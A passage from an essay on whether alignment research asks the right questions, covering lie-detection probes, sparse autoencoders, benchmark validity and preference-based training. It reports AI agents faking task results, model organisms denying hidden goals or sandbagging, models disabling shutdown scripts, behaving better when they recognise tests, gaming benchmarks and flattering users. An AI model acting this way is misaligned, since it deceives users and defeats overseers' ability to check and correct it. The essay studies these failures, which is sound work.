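The 2% figure may exaggerate the problem, because the spontaneous lies were subtle and some were hardly lies. In one of them, an AI managing shipments for a religious charity admits, in nearly the same words as the truthful answer, that explosive devices passed through its checkpoint. The detector gave the two answers almost the same score, which is hard to call a mistake.

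Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report plainer deception in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks and added pressures such as broken tools or usage limits, but left an honest response available. One agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend. It couldn't read the label, so it wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. One of their probes had an AUROC of 0.979, yet it caught only 56.8% of deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a developer who can tolerate few false alarms uses only the strictest ones. The probe read the activations of a second model as it replayed the transcripts, so a probe on the deceiving model itself might do better.

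The difference between these miss rates can reverse the decision. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is deceiving its testers about something dangerous. With the regulator's stakes from the earlier example (a gain of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't), the developer should release it only if the chance of danger is below about 9%. Without further evidence, the developer should withhold the model. If a probe with a miss rate of m and a false-alarm rate of 1% raises no alarm, the chance of danger becomes

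0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8 × 0.99).

| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Chance of danger after no alarm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as first reported | 4% | 1.0% | Release |
| The same probe, corrected | 26.8% | 6.3% | Release |
| Zhang and colleagues | 81.1% | 17.0% | Withhold |

The decision changes at a miss rate of about 40%. A developer who trusted the first figure when the last was correct would lose 8.3 on average compared with withholding the model. The rates come from different models and probes, so they illustrate the stakes but do not predict how any particular probe would perform.

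The calculation also treats the miss rate for one answer as the miss rate for the whole model. If the developer asked ten questions and the misses were independent, the probe would have only a 12% chance of missing all ten lies, and the absence of an alarm would justify release. But if the probe misses one lie because it detects the wrong thing, it will probably miss the other nine for the same reason.

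The false-alarm rate can change as well. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on ordinary chatbot answers, which may differ considerably from honest answers to questions about hidden goals. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on one set of lies and used it on another, a threshold that caught 99% of the lies also flagged roughly half of the honest answers from the smaller Llama model. A developer would have to set the threshold again using honest answers to its own test questions.

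### Deciding which answers are deceptive

To measure a miss rate, researchers need answers they can confidently label as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough such answers. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

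Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned only a response to a name, without any plan to mislead her. A detector that catches this behaviour might still miss a planned deception.

Another is role-play. MASK, a widely used honesty test, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The insider-trading test also casts the model in a role, as a trading bot called Alpha. Nobody tells Alpha to lie to its boss, but the model may still be lying as part of playing the character.

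A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been an honest mistake. After the MASK scenarios, by contrast, it almost always gave its real identity when asked to stop role-playing.

Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic deception. They object that nobody can currently show that it does, and a developer would need such evidence before taking a costly step like pausing the use of a model.

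### Rival formulations, a premortem and a table of results

"Can a probe detect deception?" already contains a solution, like the engineers' question about faster elevators. Without the probe, there are at least four formulations:

| Formulation | What would count as a correct alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model trying to mislead someone? | An attempt to create a false belief | Somebody has to establish what the model wants |
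| Is it saying something it believes to be false? | Any knowing falsehood, even a harmless one | A model can mislead people with true statements |
| Does its report match what it did? | A misleading report, whatever the model believed | There has to be a record of what it did |
| Does it have a dangerous goal? | A dangerous goal, even one the model is unaware of | The goal may not show in any test |

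Smith and colleagues focus on the first formulation. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, chose the second to avoid judging a model's intentions, and Zhang and colleagues chose the third. The fourth is closest to what the developer needs to know before a release. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, and such a model could pass a perfect lie detector.

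They nevertheless concentrate on the second formulation, because the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goal to pursue it consistently without getting caught. This is a reasonable bet, but a developer who accepts it should say so. Their "strong hope", which they consider well out of reach, is that a detector will support claims such as a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Their "weak hope" is that it will be one useful tool among many, even if it detects only something correlated with lying.

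If the question doesn't specify a probe, simpler methods can also be compared. *Telling FIBS* asked models with hidden goals whether they had answered truthfully, and compared how likely they were to say yes and no. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the paper's own elaborate new probe. A study that compared only probes would not have shown that a simpler method worked about as well.

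For the premortem, the team could suppose that the probe met its target in every test, the developer released the model because of it, and the model had been deceiving its testers all along. The list might include these entries:

1. The probe had learned to detect something that usually accompanies lying. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, told models to answer in square brackets, then gave probes a choice between a true answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a false answer in the right one, "[11]". A probe that really tracks obedience will prefer the false answer. All eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of three tests of this kind. A new probe passed all three, but it may still rely on some other cue that nobody has tested.
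2. The testers met the wrong character. In *Telling FIBS*, one model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny it. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of the same denials.
3. The model misled people by leaving things out, but the test set contained only direct lies.
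4. Training had taught the model to evade the probe. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models against a detector, and they say that stronger claims may require it.

With invented cut-offs based on the calculation above, the table of results could look like this:

| Miss rate on deception the model chose, at a 1% false-alarm rate | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | Accept no alarm as sufficient evidence for release |
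| 20% to 40% | Release only if a different kind of test agrees |
| Over 40% | Leave the probe out of the decision |
| Unknown, because nobody agrees on enough cases | Leave the probe out and pay for better cases |

The last row best describes the present situation, but surprisingly few cases would be enough to change that. If a probe caught 14 typical deceptions in a row, the developer could rule out a miss rate of 20% or more with 95% confidence. Testing it on another ten thousand instructed lies would be less useful, because the developer would do the same thing whatever the results.

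### No client to complain

Kimball's clients could say that an answer made no sense, the tenants in Ackoff's fable could stop complaining, and patients could tell the James Lind Alliance that researchers were studying the wrong treatments. In alignment research, the developer can explain what decision a study should serve, but cannot tell the researchers whether they have correctly described a failure that nobody has seen.

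Researchers now have more real cases to study than when Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025. *Telling FIBS* cites several incidents from 2026 in which agents broke out of their test environments, hacked organisations and tried to mislead people. But the systems that would cause the most harm may not exist yet, and a probe that works on these agents may not work on a more capable model that plans over a longer period.

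Failures may also stay hidden, because successful deception looks like honesty. A doctor who chooses the wrong treatment can see that the patient is still ill, but a long period without alarms could mean either that the model is honest or that the probe doesn't work.

Researchers have three partial substitutes for a client. The one that takes the least work is a threat model, a stated account of how an AI system would come to cause a particular harm. For the release decision, the account might be that during testing the model conceals a goal its developer did not intend, denies having it whenever asked, and pursues it after release, when fewer people are watching. Researchers would then need a probe that can detect a consistent denial under direct questioning. A study in which the model gives wrong trivia answers on request would not be enough.

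Natarajan and colleagues found that naming the kind of deception can improve detection considerably. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with the original instructions scored an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe whose training instructions described dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Across ten data sets, the average rose from 0.689 with the original probe to 0.797 with the best-matching probe for each set. The researchers chose these matches after seeing the results, so the second average is an upper limit, but experiments on synthetic data suggested that a developer who knew the kind of deception in advance could get close to it. A precise threat model can still describe a danger that never arises.

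The second substitute is a model trained to misbehave, called a model organism. Cooney and colleagues made 13. Some, for example, believed that the user was female and used this when translating into French, but denied knowing it. The researchers kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. For Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe, the median fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

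Training did not fully explain the result, because the probe also did badly when the researchers gave the model the same secret in a prompt. The type of lie seems to matter as well as its origin. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for models trained to underperform. Probes clearly flagged one model, Cedar, but rated another, Oak, no more deceptive when it was underperforming than when it had the password that restored its full ability.

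The most favourable results so far come from *Telling FIBS*, which trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. About half contained a falsehood, usually one that contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. The researchers tested the probes on eight model organisms that falsely denied having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' collection. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of these, just above 0.8 on two, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths. The researchers argue that this last model may not have believed it had the goal, and report that AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but a team that can reclassify its misses as honest answers should decide the criteria for doing so before seeing the scores.

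Cooney and colleagues point out that all such tests are circular. To show that a model organism is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection, so the tests can include only lies that somebody can already detect in some way. Their own selection favoured an AI judge that reads the model's reasoning and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. A model that never reveals its belief would not have been included.

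The third substitute is a published research agenda that gives reasons for its priorities. Smith and colleagues cite papers and essays from 2016 to 2025 that name deception detection as a major use for research on models' internal workings. Such a list shows that the question is popular, but an outsider can learn more from the reasons for an agenda's priorities. Smith and colleagues put better test cases first because they consider the lack of them the main obstacle to progress. Cooney and colleagues recommend training detectors on more varied model organisms, but add that testing auditing methods in general may be a better use of extra effort, since better model organisms would help many methods at once. A critic can dispute these claims without waiting for a disaster. But people who write agendas usually work in the field, so, like the reviewers of a registered report, they may share its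 blind spots.

### Checking what a safety score measures

Once researchers have chosen a question, they usually need a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring models. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposed a numerical check on safety benchmarks. It scored dozens of chatbots and measured how closely their scores on each benchmark correlated with their general capability and the computing power used to train them.

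Suppose five successive models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on general capability, and 41, 50, 58, 71 and 79 on a safety benchmark. The correlation is above 0.99, so the next model will probably score higher on the safety benchmark even without any safety research. A team that reports this improvement as progress in safety may be taking credit for something that would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* found high correlations for many of the benchmarks it examined.

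Lie detection partly has this problem. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models and found that all four worked better on instructed lies when the model was more capable, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A probe may therefore score higher on this year's model than on last year's without having improved.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a developer may need to know how safe a model is regardless of what makes it safe. *Safetywashing* notes that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random numbers, for example, would have a correlation near zero. The check also doesn't test whether instructed lies are a good substitute for chosen ones, since detection of both could improve with capability.

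A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, divides construct validity into several parts, including face validity and content validity. A benchmark that instructs models to lie has face validity, because a model that says something false on request appears to be lying. But its content validity is poor if it doesn't cover omissions and evasive wording.

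*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two parts of construct validity that researchers can check numerically. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give related scores, and discriminant validity means that those tests can be distinguished from tests of other abilities. The original probe's AUROC was 0.984 on one of Natarajan and colleagues' data sets and 0.374 on another, which suggests that the two data sets do not measure the same thing. The test with square brackets checks whether a probe can distinguish lying from disobedience.

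Criterion validity means that a score predicts the outcome people care about. For a deception benchmark, this outcome would be undetected deception after release. Researchers can calculate the other correlations now, but they may have to wait years to calculate the correlation with undetected deception, and by then the models will have changed.

### When agents do the research

AI agents can now do some alignment research if someone gives them a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the scores on three to five benchmarks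 and tried again. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

The agents' top-scoring method improved the result on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of them, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each. Five agents at roughly $4 an hour each cost about $128 in that time, not counting the computers that trained the models. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for the eight hours allowed. The comparison favours the agents, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores.

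The benchmarks defined what the agents were looking for. For deception, they penalised a model for stating, under pressure, something it knew to be false, which is the second of the four formulations above. If the developer's actual concern is dangerous goals, the agents will solve the wrong problem, however quickly and cheaply they work.

Research agents can improve a benchmark more than the behaviour it stands for without cheating. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In two-thirds of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The other attempts could still have improved the benchmark more than the behaviour. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research on this gap between a measure and the real goal. The gap comes from the measure, whatever the agent intends,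 and widens as the agent optimises harder.

If methods' benchmark scores and true benefits each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5, then the true benefit of the highest-scoring method is, on average, half its score.

| Methods tried | Average score of the winner | Average true benefit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

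Chen and colleagues' agents typically found their best method among about 150. More attempts still help in this example, but they also make the score more misleading. If the correlation were zero, the score would rise just as fast but the benefit would stay at zero. If the correlation were negative, each extra attempt would do harm on average.

Using several benchmarks reduces the risk. When the agents optimised only one, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the scores so that an agent got nothing unless it improved on every benchmark. The hidden benchmark and a separate audit through simulated conversations gave further protection. But if every benchmark uses the same formulation of the problem, scores can improve on all of them while the real problem remains.

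Faster research reduces the work wasted on a badly chosen metric, but not the harm done by acting on the result. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and acting on the answer to the wrong question would do harm equivalent to another 200 weeks of work. The total loss is 300 weeks. If agents cut the project to one week, the loss is still 201. Suppose also that the chance of finding a better formulation starts at 20% and halves each week. Under the earlier rule, the team should then spend six weeks looking in either case, which would be a small part of the longer project but nearly all of the shorter one.

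Agents can also produce many more results than people can examine. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw the score, so that a person could check what it had tried. They consider research on their ten failures comparatively safe to automate, because fixed benchmarks measure whether a method works. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that without such benchmarks, people could miss an agent's errors because human judgement is flawed.

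New or rare failures often have no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations of AI systems to forecast which failures the next generation will have, though the model could learn only from failures that somebody had noticed.

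## Alignment programmes accused of solving the wrong problem

Some alignment researchers say that whole programmes in their field are solving the wrong problem. The charge is easy to make because nearly every study works on something simpler than what its funders care about. It is justified when researchers meant to solve one problem, solved another, and never stated what people could learn about the first from an answer to the second. That claim has to be specific enough to turn out false, so "this will help us understand AI" doesn't count.

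Simplifying a problem is not an error of the third kind if the researchers state how the simplified problem relates to the original. The regulator's cell-culture study, for example, included an estimate of how often unsafe treatments cause the chemical change. If that estimate had been wrong, the researchers would have made an ordinary factual mistake, which someone could have found by checking. Disagreeing about which problem matters more is not an error of this kind either. The caseworker who studies individual households is asking a sound question, even if the mayor thinks the city's rate is more important. The test uses the researchers' stated goal, so it works whether problems are found or made.

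### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Its early researchers hoped to read a network roughly as a programmer reads code, and so find dangerous behaviour before it caused harm. One obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes work on superposition as a foundation for the field's larger aims.

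Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that turns a list of activations into a much longer list, in which almost every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Its training minimises

squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × number of non-zero entries,

where λ sets how much sparsity counts. Each entry in the long list is a candidate feature, which people label by looking at the text that activates it.

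A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on this method, measuring progress mainly by an autoencoder's error at a given level of sparsity. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported testing their autoencoders on a practical task, recognising prompts from people who wanted help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous text.

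Classifiers built from a few readable features handled unfamiliar prompts worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting such classifiers to ignore accidental quirks of the training prompts. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit even the training set. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

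The autoencoders caused part of the problem by discarding information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help expose quirks in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such quirks before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe and so slightly biased the comparison against the autoencoders.

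Other researchers also found autoencoders disappointing for *steering*, which means changing a model's activations as it writes so that it brings in a chosen concept, such as baseball. On AxBench, a steering test from 2025, autoencoders lost to simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame much of this on bad labels. They labelled features using the tags Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. With these labels, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

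### A good score without the right features

These results suggest that low reconstruction error is a poor sign of having found the right features. Suppose that concepts A and B each add 1 to their own coordinate of the activations. Both are present in 80% of texts, only A in 10% and only B in 10%. An autoencoder with a single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations perfectly when both are present. When only one is present, it reconstructs (1, 0) or (0, 1) as (½, ½), a squared error of ½. The average squared size of the activations is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the average squared error is 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. The autoencoder therefore accounts for 94% of the average squared size, although its one feature matches neither concept.

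*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in 2026, found a much larger gap in artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs it tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, acknowledges the mistake. The team could not say what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It no longer considers reducing the error a good aim, because it sees no clear goal that this would serve. By the test above, this part of the work was an error of the third kind, because the team meant to make models understandable but instead improved a score with no stated link to that goal. The wider programme was not such an error, because its researchers had said why untangling features should help,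 and their prediction about unfamiliar prompts provided a link specific enough to be proved wrong.

Defenders reply that the practical tests used autoencoders for the wrong job. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be weak at acting on concepts people already know, like harmful intent, but are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. DeepMind largely agrees, and credits autoencoders and a related method with revealing a hidden goal and unexpected planning inside models. After seeing their results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also became less sure that a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known danger, but weak evidence against using them to find unknown concepts.

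The team could have exposed the gap in 2024 by drafting an empty results table, as market researchers do, and writing what they would do next beside each possible result. Beside "error falls by a tenth", they could have written little except "keep reducing the error". They could also have compared autoencoders with a linear probe from the start, though the comparison had to be a serious one. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how researchers who wanted autoencoders to win repeatedly found promising results, but the advantage disappeared once they had looked hard for a good simple method.

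### Full understanding as the goal

DeepMind now wants each interpretability project to name a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards advanced AI going well, and a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the team believe it had made progress towards the North Star. The team tries simple methods first, and spends about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a task that could validate the findings.

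Four days later, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the older goal of understanding networks completely. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer several false assumptions at once. Full understanding should also stay useful for longer, because a developer who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of telling whether it will work on a very different model. Without that knowledge, the developer may get no warning before the method stops working.

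Gao says that the ambitious programme does have ways to measure progress. One is to replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model performs worse. Another is to test a proposed circuit, a small group of components thought to produce some behaviour, by disabling everything else and seeing whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers needed over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's group has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so in models it had trained from scratch to be simple, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures.

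One commenter objected that the goal is unattainable because nobody can hold all of a model's detail in mind. Even a reliable answer to a single question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is harder because other components often take over when researchers disable one. Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that practical methods are limited. Training a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, whereas a developer who understood the cause could fix the cause instead.

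Gao's programme passes the test. Gao explains how full understanding would help with alignment, and the programme's measures can show failure, as the zeros do. Gao and DeepMind share a final goal but disagree about which work is more likely to achieve it in time. DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, but thinks the next researcher to join the field would do more good on other work.

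### Was there a knot to untie?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata questioned the whole reason for sparse autoencoders. He argued that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. After ordinary improvements to the design of the old image network, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, where he could once interpret almost none.

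He reports similar progress with language models. In 2023, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used in a project he had started at OpenAI. He preliminarily estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, about 90% have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job.

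If Cammarata is right, many researchers spent years trying to separate concepts that hardly overlapped. That would still be a mistake of fact, because they had stated their reasoning, which was that concepts overlap and must be separated before anyone can study the network. Anyone could easily have checked by asking for a second example before building a research programme on the first. Cammarata and Chris Olah had published a single circuit as their example of superposition in action, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata never saw another and knows of no second published case.

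*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports some sharp criticism. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that people built these networks and should be at least as ambitious about understanding them as biologists are about living things.

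Hilton and Cammarata are partly measuring different things. A researcher could label every neuron and still not know how they combine, which Cammarata admits is an open question. The supporting evidence also concerns typical behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But if a dangerous behaviour occurs in one prompt in 10,000, removing the neurons behind it would barely affect the average error.

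The wider dispute remains unresolved. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool, while the company's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that translates activations into sentences. The round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used this method to discover that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. This is the kind of practical result DeepMind asked for, though Anthropic is also still pursuing deeper understanding.

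### Human preferences as the target

The philosophical charge against alignment research is that it aims at the wrong thing. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticise what they call the preferentist approach. This approach treats human values as preferences, rationality as satisfying them as far as possible, and alignment as making an AI system match the preferences of one person or of many people combined.

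The usual training method shows what is at stake. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

They then train the AI system to produce answers with high scores. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident medical answer to a cautious one. The confident answer's score will be higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. The difference is the same whether the other 30% slightly preferred caution or were doctors who could see that the confident answer was dangerous. Using a hundred times as many raters would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

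Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object first that preferences leave out the reasons behind them. Someone who calls an answer kind or honest is also saying why they prefer it. Some values may also be impossible to place on one scale. A person torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician may still be torn if the law firm adds $100 to its offer. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, the extra $100 should settle the choice.

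The standard reply is that such a person is irrational because others can exploit them. They might swap the improved law offer for the music career, then swap that for the original law offer, because they consider each new option no worse than the last, and end up $100 poorer. But philosophers such as Elliott Thornley have pointed out that people can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down, which doesn't require them to rank every pair of careers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that neither people nor AI systems have to maximise a single utility function to be rational. They add that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable in the first place.

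They propose aligning each system with the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and letting everyone the system affects negotiate those standards. A good assistant, like a good accountant, will sometimes refuse a client's request.

There are good replies to these criticisms. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "preferences" for everything a person might care about, over the whole of the future, and wants machines to remain uncertain about them. In that sense, preferences already include kindness and honesty. Developers who collect comparisons can also defend the method on the grounds that people often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify in advance. Many developers ask raters to judge answers by written criteria rather than by their own wishes, so the data already reflect a role for the model. OpenAI and Anthropic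 have published long documents on how their models should behave. This is close to what the critics want, except that the companies wrote the standards without negotiating them with everyone affected. Negotiation would bring back the difficulty of combining conflicting views.

Most of this critique is a disagreement about the goal. Someone who wants an assistant to do what its user prefers, and builds one that does, has solved the intended problem, even if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that goal is wrong. But they do identify a place where real errors of the third kind can occur, when developers infer what is good for people from what those people approve of.

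OpenAI made an error of the third kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Trial users had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests before release measured flattery. OpenAI wanted a helpful assistant but partly optimised for users' immediate approval. If its researchers had written down the quantity they were estimating as "the share of answers a user likes immediately", someone might have asked whether users would still like those answers a month later.

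### The hard part of alignment

In July 2022, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed a series of research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argued that most of them could succeed on their own terms and still not help with the hard part, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to generalise to almost everything, and that the methods that had kept it aligned will not generalise with them. His main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had many descendants. For a long time what people wanted served that end well enough, but then they became intelligent enough to invent contraception.

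Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind divided his argument into three claims later that year:

1. An AI system's capabilities will generalise to many domains.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
3. People will not be able to intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system while it happens.

They treated two further points as optional, that the capabilities all arrive together and that they arrive suddenly. A researcher who accepts all three claims and wants to prevent the resulting disaster, but works on something without saying how it would help, has made an error of the third kind. A researcher who rejects the second or third claim may only be simplifying, because experiments on current models can then teach lessons that carry over.

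Quintin Pope disputed the analogy between human evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). People learn far more in a lifetime than genes can pass on, so human abilities grew rapidly once culture let each generation keep what the last had learned. Developers train an AI system's abilities directly, and Pope sees no comparable store of lost learning that AI systems could suddenly begin to keep. Anthropic gave a different defence in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, the company wants research that would help in easy and intermediate cases, and that would produce evidence to warn the world if the problem turned out to be nearly impossible. On this account, the research could be useful even if Soares is right, because it could produce that evidence.

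Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah of DeepMind had a version of the same argument below Google DeepMind's essay in December 2025. Ngo complained that most of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. He wrote that some researchers produce evidence to persuade politicians and others try to engineer better models, but few seek scientific understanding that would let people know in advance whether a solution works. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have explained beforehand how their theories would be useful. Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and that several current lines of work, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could make the difference between catastrophe and safety.

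Shah also thinks the value of small improvements should depend on how likely success already is. Suppose the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x sums up everything that helps or hurts, and a project adds 0.1 to x.

| Chance of success before the project | Chance afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 points |

On this picture, a pessimist has reason to look for something radical, and someone who thinks the odds are roughly even has reason to support many small projects. Shah finds it odd that Ngo puts the chance of doom below 50% but still distrusts small projects. Ngo distrusts them because he can't tell whether much of this work adds to x or subtracts from it. That worry is serious, but it also applies to scientific breakthroughs, since a better theory of intelligence could help people build dangerous systems sooner.

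### What recent misbehaviour shows

When Soares wrote, most of the evidence on either side was analogy. Researchers can now study systems that do misbehave, though interpreting a given case takes work. In one of DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. Once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction.

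Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 come closer to Soares's concern. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Earlier tests had partly stopped measuring alignment because the model had become more capable, which is the sort of failure the second claim predicts. But researchers noticed the problem before release and partly corrected it, as people who trust experiments would expect. DeepMind notes that the subtracted direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, although it doubts this.

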